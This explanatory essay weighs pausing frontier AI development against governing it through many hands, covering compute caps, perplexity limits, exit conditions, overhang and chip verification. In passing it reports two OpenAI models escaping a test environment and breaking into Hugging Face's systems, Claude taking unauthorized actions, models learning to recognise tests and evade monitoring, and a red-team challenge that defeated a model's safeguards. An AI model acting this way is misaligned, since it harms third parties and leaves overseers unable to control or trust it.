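# Pausing advanced AI development or governing it through many hands: feasibility, costs and how to compare them

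## What each side proposes

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and, more recently, the heads of the companies doing this work have argued over whether it should stop for a while. Some want a pause, meaning a temporary stop to building systems more capable than those that exist, usually with existing systems still in use. Critics answer that nobody can enforce a stop, or that too much would be lost by it. Many of them would rather rely on a large number of independent researchers, developers and rule-makers to make AI safe and spread its benefits. Distributed governance is oversight shared among states, regulators, courts, auditors, companies and the public, with no single body in charge. The two approaches can overlap, since a treaty to pause needs inspectors and courts,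 and one regulator among many may have the power to order a halt.

### How companies make a frontier model

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very large number of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a number called a weight. During training, the network makes a prediction for each example it receives, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. By repeating this over an enormous body of text and images, the network learns patterns that nobody programmed. Developers then use chosen examples and scored tasks to train the model to follow instructions and work through problems in steps, a stage called post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation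 when the model is used, and less from size alone.

The inputs to AI development are data, algorithms and compute, the computing power that specialised chips supply. Researchers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the largest training run known as of mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One Nvidia H100, the chip usually used as the unit of computing capacity, performs roughly 10^15 operations a second at its peak and would take about 16,000 years to complete that run. The largest data centre known at that date, which had a capital cost of $35 billion and computing power equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, could in principle do it in just over a week. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

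Denain and Wu point out that before the final training run that produces a named model, companies spend compute on experiments at various scales, on generating synthetic data and on models they never release. A rule that covers only the final run therefore leaves out much of the research.

Few organisations can pay for all this. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Staying at the frontier costs far more. Anthropic's computing power and the facilities around it cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Epoch AI also calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Other developers rent much of the compute they use from such firms. The United States and China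 account for nearly all frontier training compute in the database charted in Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*.

So a pause would need to bind only a few parties, at least at first. But the chips are less concentrated than the models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 the five best-resourced developers together probably had access to less than half of the world's supply. An agreement among those five would therefore leave much of the hardware uncovered.

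### Pause, ban, pacing and delayed release

Public argument often runs together four proposals that would stop quite different things.

A pause halts the building of more capable systems for a set time or until certain conditions hold. The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants a treaty among all members of the United Nations and an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with power to approve large training runs and deployments. The treaty would cover models with more than 10^12 parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), more than 10^25 FLOP of training, or expected abilities beyond GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of early 2023. Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, would be exempt. Training Grok 4 took about fifty times the compute threshold, so a treaty on these terms would now forbid companies to repeat runs they have already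 done, unless they could guarantee safety. PauseAI also accepts that the safety problem may have no solution, in which case its pause would never end.

An indefinite ban puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to lift it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly every field. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported developing it. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was not a temporary pause. But the call covers only superintelligence, and it doesn't specify who would decide what counts as superintelligence or when scientists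 broadly agree. PauseAI's "pause" is stricter in one respect, because it covers systems far short of superintelligence.

Pacing slows the growth of capability without stopping it. The best-known definition comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take adequate time to align their models (make them behave as intended) and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so. Pacing can include short stops. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that in November 2026 Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks and undertook not to use a new frontier model for capability research in the first 14 days after training. A six-week delay at one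 company is shorter than a pause and also narrower, because the company's rivals carry on.

Delaying a model's release restricts only who may use the finished model. Amodei's June 2026 proposal was of this type. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026) describes it as requiring third-party tests for models above a compute threshold and giving the state power to block or reverse deployment if assessors found unacceptable risk. Such a rule can keep a dangerous tool from criminals, but it does not stop the developer from using the model internally. This omission has become more serious as models take over the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026. Amodei's November proposals would extend the state's blocking power to internal training.

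### Three claims inside distributed governance

The case for governing AI through many hands also combines three claims, about research, rules and money, and any one of them can be true while the others are false.

The research claim is that many independent groups should work on AI and its safety. Much of its appeal comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says these models have significant research and commercial benefits, especially for groups with few resources. It also warns that nobody can recall them after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily.

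Supporters of distributed governance propose that many bodies make and enforce the rules, so that no company or government decides alone. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked Amodei whether the industry should police itself when the man proposing the slowdown runs the company that is winning the race. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that sets up four layers of checks on each company, among them an outside evaluator and an independent committee of the company's board. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, nonetheless describes the result as industry self-regulation. The four layers do little to distribute governance unless someone outside the company can stop a model.

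Some proposals concern how the gains from AI are shared. A statement on India and the Global South, carried by the news agency AAP, lists "fair access to compute and data" among the essentials. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Amodei believes AI naturally tends to concentrate economic power. Anthropic's proposed remedies include capital accounts, wage insurance and a wider safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). None of these measures requires more developers or more regulators. A government could tax a single monopoly and share out the proceeds, and an industry supervised by thirty agencies could still send all its profits to a few shareholders. So evidence that open research finds more faults, for example, does not show that ordinary people will be better off.

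### From an open letter to company policy

The idea of a pause reached a wide public in March 2023, when signatories of an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if companies did not act quickly. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that other research and existing products could continue. The leading developers continued training AI systems after the letter was published.

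Amodei still thinks the proposal to pause made little sense in 2023. He argues that the models of that year could barely act as agents or deceive anyone, and that studying their dangers would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models are worth studying, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This argument is convenient for his company, which did not stop in 2023, but it is still fair to ask anyone who proposes a halt, at any date, how the time would be used.

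In June 2026 Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier AI development. Its reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Anthropic said a meaningful pause would require several well-resourced developers in several countries to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had stopped. It would also require decisions about what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. If such verification were possible, Anthropic expected that it would slow or pause when others at or near the frontier verifiably did. A single company could stop immediately, but that would mainly change which company was ahead. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*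 reported that OpenAI had taken a different position a day earlier, arguing that democratic governments should decide the pace, rather than any one laboratory or company.

On 28 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, employees of frontier AI companies issued a statement. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to back international work on tools, both technical and political, that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It does not ask anyone to use those tools to slow development. By mid-September, 1,386 employees had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies within hours, according to Fortune (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said "they don't want a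 pause" in an interview with Nolan (2026) for *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

By the start of September, both companies had nonetheless paused some training and slowed some releases, though "neither is stopping", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei called for slower growth in capability and proposed three steps. First, each company would give embedded outside evaluators employee-like access. Second, companies and governments in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, those governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as compliance could be verified.

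Amodei (2026) published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. It outlines legislation that includes a speed limit on using new models to build the next ones. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe development is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to doubt that development could be safe. Calling a pause infeasible is consistent with what the company said in June, since the means of verifying one still did not exist, but calling it undesirable is harder to reconcile with the company's view in June that the option of a pause would be good to have.

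### Who holds which position

PauseAI and its allies want a treaty. In the US Senate, Bernie Sanders has pushed for a forced pause and for making the most advanced AI illegal. Company leaders mostly favour pacing. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, all backed Amodei's first essay within nine hours. Berkowitz also suggests that they have a motive besides fear of the technology, because public restraint may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Some insiders sound more alarmed. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed "for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

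The White House opposes any halt and told the companies to press ahead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, also opposes one. He argues that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up, and he suspects the companies of seeking rules that would shut out competitors. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, also dissented in September. Their disagreement with the company leaders is narrower than its tone suggests, because Amodei concedes that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. The two sides disagree about how much of that lead to give up. Treaty campaigners reject the premise that this lead limits a slowdown, because their agreement would bind China as well.

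### Four tests for both courses

The feasibility of a pause depends on whether outsiders can detect hidden training and whether rivals will keep to an agreement when they could gain by secretly breaking it. For distributed governance to work, independent researchers need access to models and chips that a few firms control, and regulators need the skill to judge a model and the legal power to block it.

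Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is even partly right, a pause would mean that some people die of diseases AI could have cured. The drawbacks of governing AI through many hands include duplicated work, conflicting rules and released models that nobody can take back.

A pause lowers risk to the extent that researchers use the time to make AI safer and less careful developers do not catch up. Involving more people in research and oversight lowers risk if they find and fix dangers faster than wider access creates them.

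A pause can preserve the current ranking of companies and countries, or give the lead to whoever cheats. Spreading the work across many groups may still leave the profits and decision-making power with the few firms that own the data centres.

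## Deciding what stops and what restarts it

Anyone who drafts a pause has to specify which activity must stop and what event allows it to restart. Choosing the activity is hard because AI improves through several inputs at once. If the pause limits only one input, the others keep growing, and developers will move money and staff to whatever remains legal.

### A compute cap and the research ban behind it

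The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that has long argued that superintelligence could cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 500 times that amount, and PauseAI's limit is ten times higher than the treaty's. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to disclose its code and data beforehand, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission. The coalition could make exceptions, even above the top limit, for work such as medical technology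 and self-driving cars.

Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP of training compute by mid-2025. People could keep using them, but any further training would be limited to 10^23 FLOP. Without that limit, developers could keep improving old models through post-training, the source of many recent gains.

The authors would rather limit what models can do, but they cap the computation used in training because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities beforehand, whereas inspectors can count chips and hours. To support the cap, every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move within 120 days to a declared site that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s at peak speed take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24, so a small hidden cluster is poorly suited to breaking the cap.

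Algorithms keep improving under a compute cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP today would need less than 10^22 in a little over four years, and the draft would then let anyone train it without asking permission. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, therefore points out that a compute limit alone would not pause AI development, even if it were set below the amount of compute used today.

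For this reason the draft also bans research that advances general AI or would make violations harder to detect. It says that restricting research is normally a bad idea and aims to keep the ban narrow. It estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. But its definition of the methods behind frontier models includes network architectures, data generation and training algorithms, so the ban would cover some ordinary machine-learning research, and a committee would have to keep revising its limits.

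Even under both bans, people could get more out of existing models. The draft's definition leaves out techniques such as prompting, which do not change a model's parameters, so users could run old models for longer on each problem or in larger teams. The draft was meant to get governments to act before anyone trained a model that could automate much of AI development, because after that point they would have to control how people use models as well as how they train them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). A treaty signed now would probably need limits on use that the 2025 text lacks.

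The authors acknowledge that their agreement would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse. They also concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government is worried enough to sign it. They therefore propose to introduce it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding restrictions as political will grows. Arms control has often developed this way, but the approach is hard to reconcile with their own warning that delay spreads hardware and makes chips harder to track. If the early stages lasted three years and training efficiency kept improving at its historical rate, a given amount of compute would by then achieve what had taken 27 times as much at the start.

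### A wait before a new model helps build the next

A drafter worried mainly about recursive self-improvement could restrict the use of AI in AI research without restricting training runs. Deciding which uses to restrict would be difficult. Companies have used models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on their chips, and Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. A total ban on using AI in AI research would undo much of that, and someone would have to decide, task by task, what counts as AI research. Human researchers could still continue their work, with as many chips as they could buy.

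Under legislation Amodei outlined on 30 November, a developer that trained a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on a trial basis. Parekh notes that safety and security staff may use the new model during that time, and that Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments. Amodei told readers that even a limited delay prevents a new model from being used immediately to develop its successor, and that Anthropic may lengthen the delay.

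During a wait, the developer can continue nearly all its other work, including buying chips, collecting data and running experiments with the help of the previous model. Suppose that a new model lets a laboratory do research one and a half times as fast as the old one did. A 14-day wait would set the staff back by less than five days, because the work they complete in that time with the old model would have taken a little over nine days with the new one. A 90-day wait would set them back by 30 days.

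In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2026) makes a more generous calculation and is still appalled. If six more generations of Claude separate us from a system that nobody can stop, and all progress ceases during each wait, then waiting 14 days each time delays that system by 84 days. On the same assumptions, Amodei's proposed law would delay it by 12 to 18 months. Häggström thinks a company that believes it may destroy the world should take any delay available, whatever its rivals do. Anthropic could reply that its rivals would move ahead, but this doesn't explain why it chose 14 days rather than 30.

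The better argument for a wait is that it gives people outside the research team time to examine a model before it shapes the next one, so the length of the wait should depend on how long a proper examination takes. The rule would also need a firm definition of "significantly greater capabilities", because a developer could otherwise avoid the wait by releasing a series of improvements that are each too small to trigger it.

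### A ceiling on measured capability

Amodei's outline also includes capability thresholds, which would block the training or deployment of a model whose safety had not improved to match. Such thresholds require a way to measure capability, and OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested one eight days earlier. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that companies should compare models by perplexity and published OpenAI's figures as a first step.

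Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually followed, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is 64^(1/3), or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called log-perplexity or loss, which here is about 1.39 using the natural logarithm. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, consists of reducing this loss.

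*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" once log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that range corresponds to a choice between about two equally likely tokens. Under the proposal, developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross the first until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. One example is a replacement for the present monitoring method, in which overseers read the reasoning that a model writes out.

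A limit on perplexity would register progress that a compute cap misses, because a more efficient training method lowers perplexity without using more FLOP. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. At the old rate, a model would take 11 months to cross Pachocki's window from 0.70 to 0.68. At the new rate, it would take about 47 days, which leaves little time to negotiate a second limit after reaching the first.

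Companies divide text into tokens differently, so their perplexity scores can't be compared directly. If another laboratory splits the three-token text into six pieces and its model gives the whole text the same probability of 1/64, its perplexity is 64^(1/6), or 2, while the first model's is 4, even though the two predict equally well. Davidmanheim warns that Anthropic's models would look closer to any limit for this reason. Measuring per character instead of per token is an easy fix, provided everyone uses the same text.

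Everything that happens after pretraining is harder to deal with. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on OpenAI's chart despite being nearly three years apart. Over that period, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from post-training and models that reason step by step. A perplexity ceiling just below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

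In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company and published its loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool but gives three reasons against basing a limit on it. The first is that loss does not capture the effects of reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses scored tasks. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a falling limit on loss would have caught the weaker model first.

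Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily worsen a model's perplexity without making the model less capable. In an extreme case, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some of its recent incidents.

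Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on pretraining, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov fitted a line that predicts each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability, from its perplexity and release date. Among models with equal perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, against 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. So a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75% of the original pace. This may overstate how much a cap would slow progress, because the companies behind these models were free to improve both pretraining and post-training, and under a cap the effort now going into pretraining would move elsewhere. On the other hand, post-training may run into diminishing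 returns without better pretrained models.

Besides loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These are closer to the actual dangers but harder to measure. Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being tested, which would make a low score less reassuring. Developers also discover a model's abilities only after they have built it. A compute cap can stop a training run before it starts, while a ceiling on ability may only forbid the use of a model that is already on a company's servers, where a thief could copy it.

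### Agreeing when it is over

Governments may agree to the same limit for different reasons. One may fear that AI will escape control, while another worries about engineered pandemics, unemployment or a rival's army. These governments can then agree about every fact and still disagree about whether the danger has passed. Finke examined the exit terms of eight arms-control and environmental regimes, including the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and the Paris Agreement on climate change, and found that none specifies what achievement would make the treaty unnecessary. The terms mainly set out what happens when a member wants to leave early.

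Finke compares possible conditions for raising a compute limit by how well they track the real risk, whether everyone can tell when the parties have met them, and how much freedom they leave states.

| Condition for raising the limit | Tracks the risk | Easy to verify | Leaves states free |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |
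| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium |
| No condition | Medium | High | Low |

A fixed end date is easy to check but doesn't show that resuming development is safe, and developers can spend the last year preparing to restart. If the restart depends on counting incidents, someone who wants the limits to stay could cause incidents deliberately. Safe experience with permitted systems also reveals little about more powerful ones. A global project would remove the race between companies, but governments would have to create an organisation that might become more powerful than some of its members.

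Progress in safety is the most accurate exit condition, but it is hard to apply in practice. Signatories could ask a council of experts to judge the total risk, but they may disagree with the council about how much risk is tolerable. Or they could set a narrower test. Finke describes one by Zou and colleagues (2025), who paid people to look for inputs that would make a protected model produce harmful output. Over 3,000 hours of attempts, no tester succeeded on all ten test cases. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. If a treaty had made the first test its exit condition, signatories would have lifted the limit because of a defence that people could still break.

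Scher and colleagues want a safety field with a record of success over several years, expert agreement that its methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious global project under international monitoring. They expect this could take decades. They think a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough.

Finke would postpone deciding the conditions for raising the limit. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The model is the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, whose members committed to research before they knew what measures to take. Unlike that convention, this agreement would impose restrictions from the first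 day. Five years is about as long as a compute cap could work without a research ban, given how quickly algorithms improve.

Any party could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events forced it to. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a country outside the treaty acquired enough chips and began building, members would be free to resume by the time it finished. Four months is short for a treaty, since 72% of the agreements in a sample of 86 have longer notice periods. Finke would drop the clause if no outsider could realistically reach the frontier.

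The two proposals have opposite defaults. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the United States and China can each veto lasting changes to the thresholds, so either could keep the limits in place by refusing to raise them. Under Finke's proposal, a government that refused every proposal for five years would end the limits. People who think a premature restart could kill everyone will want the first arrangement, while those who think the pause itself does great harm will want the second.

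### What builds up in the meantime

Critics of a pause also worry about an overhang, the chips and better methods that accumulate during the pause and can be used all at once when it ends. Suppose that the available compute doubles every six months and that governments stop large training runs for two years. Companies keep buying chips because customers still want to use existing models, so after two years there is 2^4, or 16, times as much compute as at the start. When the pause ends, a developer can use this compute for a single training run 16 times larger than any it could have done before. If researchers have also cut the compute needed for the same result to a third each year, the run achieves what would have taken 16 × 9, or 144, times as much compute at the start.

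Without a pause, the world would have reached the same 144-fold increase by the same date, and probably a larger one, because the prospect of larger models attracts investment. So an overhang does not make AI more powerful than it would otherwise have been. It does remove the intermediate models, at two, four and eight times the compute, from which testers and regulators would have learned something. In exchange, researchers get two extra years with the models they already have. Amodei objected to the 2023 letter on the grounds that the models of that year were too primitive for researchers to learn much from them. Any later pause raises the same question about the models available at the time.

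One reply is that governments can cap chip production too. The arithmetic supports this for hardware. If the stock of compute doubles every six months, factories made half of today's stock in the last six months. If they kept producing at that rate, each half-year would add half of the original stock, and after two years there would be three times as much compute instead of 16 times as much. If production stopped, the stock would not grow.

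But methods would keep improving unless governments also restricted research, so three times as many chips would do the work of 27 times as many. Developers also rarely put all their compute into one training run, so even without new chips they could start a much larger run by diverting machines from other work. Rationing chips would make the policy more burdensome for everyone, because the same chips run the models that a pause is supposed to leave available. Scher and colleagues chose to track new chips and leave existing ones in use to preserve the benefits of those models. They acknowledge that this would let a country that broke the agreement move quickly, whereas if the chips and factories were dismantled, rebuilding them might take a decade or more.

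A gradual exit deals with the jump more directly. Finke envisages raising the compute limit in steps. If the limit doubled every six months after the pause, developers would have to wait two years to fully use a 16-fold stock, and regulators could stop after any step that went badly. This works only if the inspectors stay on and governments are still willing to enforce a limit when many companies own enough hardware to exceed it.

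### Whether temporary halts stay temporary

Biology has three precedents for stopping research on safety grounds. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other molecular biologists published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them in the following years as experience suggested the hazards were smaller than people had feared.

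In October 2014 the United States government paused new funding for gain-of-function experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after officials set up a procedure for reviewing such projects. Nobody had shown that the experiments were safe, and people continued to argue about their risks. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt to federal funding for dangerous work of this kind.

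Nobody has lifted the restrictions on cloning human beings. After scientists announced Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off. An advisory commission recommended a law that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Congress passed no such law, but many other countries enacted bans without an end date. Cloning was medically dangerous, but many people also objected on moral grounds that no experiment could settle. Few scientists or companies had much to gain from repealing the bans.

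In the first two cases, the people who wanted to resume were influential and could offer a procedure to replace the halt. AI resembles those cases in one respect, which is the enormous demand for more capable systems. But an AI pause could become more like the cloning bans if its exit conditions grew to include broad social questions. Scher and colleagues mention that world leaders might also require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power before lifting the restrictions. Each added condition may be reasonable, but it makes it less likely that everyone will ever agree the conditions have been met.

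Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argued against an open-ended halt in a 2023 essay, *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. Barnett divides past moratoria broadly into those that governments or scientists soon lifted and those that became lasting bans. He thinks an AI pause could easily become a lasting ban, which would do far more harm than a brief pause because it would postpone the benefits indefinitely. Political incentives make this plausible. An official who permits a disaster takes the blame for it, but nobody can identify the patients a blocked system would have saved. If a pause works, there are also no catastrophes, and its supporters can take that as proof that it should continue.

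Whether an expiry date works as a safeguard depends on what the members do when it arrives. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Leaving out an exit clause is riskier, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties a country generally cannot withdraw from a treaty without one unless the other parties consent or the treaty implies a right to withdraw.

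Treaties can also end sooner than intended. The United States and the Soviet Union gave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty unlimited duration in 1972, and the United States left it 30 years later. Japan's notice of withdrawal ended the Washington Naval Treaty, which had limited the size of warships. The pressure to leave an AI agreement would be stronger than it ever was for cloning, because a government that resumed development early could hope for a large military and economic advantage. Barnett's fear therefore applies most to a pause that nearly every country enforces and nobody expects to gain by breaking. A weaker agreement is more likely to collapse within a few years, with the overhang intact.

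Some advocates would accept a permanent pause. PauseAI would do so if the safety problem has no solution, and Finke cites an argument by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that people should never develop certain levels of AI capability. Advocates who hold this view should tell the public plainly that the pause might not end. A government that promises a temporary pause should be able to name who decides when it ends, what evidence they will consider and what happens if they cannot agree.

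## Checking that a pause is kept

A government that stops training larger models will want evidence that its rivals have stopped too. Most plans for verifying this begin with chips, because nobody can copy or download a chip and very few companies can make one.

### Counting chips as they leave the factory

According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), nearly all leading-edge AI chips are made by TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures designs from Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processor. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Production is concentrated because the work is difficult. The smallest features on a chip approach the size of atoms, and designers have found it easier to hire TSMC than to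 learn its methods. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build. Inspectors at a small number of plants could therefore record almost every new AI chip and follow it to the data centre that installs it.

Inspectors could also check the factories' reported output against their purchases. A company that under-reports its output still has to buy memory, packaging and silicon wafers. Epoch AI's *Data on AI chip components* (2026) converts estimates of chip production into the quantity of each component used, then compares the result with world supply. Inspectors could instead start with component sales and work back to the number of chips. If memory makers had sold much more than the declared chips contain, some chips would be undeclared.

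China is building its own supply chain. American export controls restricted Huawei's access to TSMC, and Huawei's chips, which are made in other factories, accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025. A memory shortage is holding Huawei back, but Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. If an agreement gave inspectors no access to Chinese factories, they would miss a small share of AI chips today but a considerably larger share in two years.

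Tracking new chips does not cover those already sold, which numbered roughly 20 million by late 2025. Chip companies do not consistently publish their sales, so outsiders estimate them from revenue, prices and analysts' reports. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two, and the database leaves out smaller manufacturers. Inspectors with a legal right to see invoices would do better, but invoices show only the original buyer, and buyers sometimes resell. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate, 660,000, is about a third of all the compute in China. A treaty would probably need an amnesty, because the owners would have to admit to having smuggled chips before inspectors could register them.

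### Matching the books to the buildings

Once governments have declared their data centres, inspectors can count the chips at those sites and compare the total with the number that factories have made. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's public data to show how large the difference would be at present. Of 20.2 million chips, researchers can trace 15.7 million to a company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in China and the rest belong to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI has matched only 15% of the chips to specific buildings, so most chips with a known owner still have no known location. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined effort could leave only around a million chips unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper bound on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

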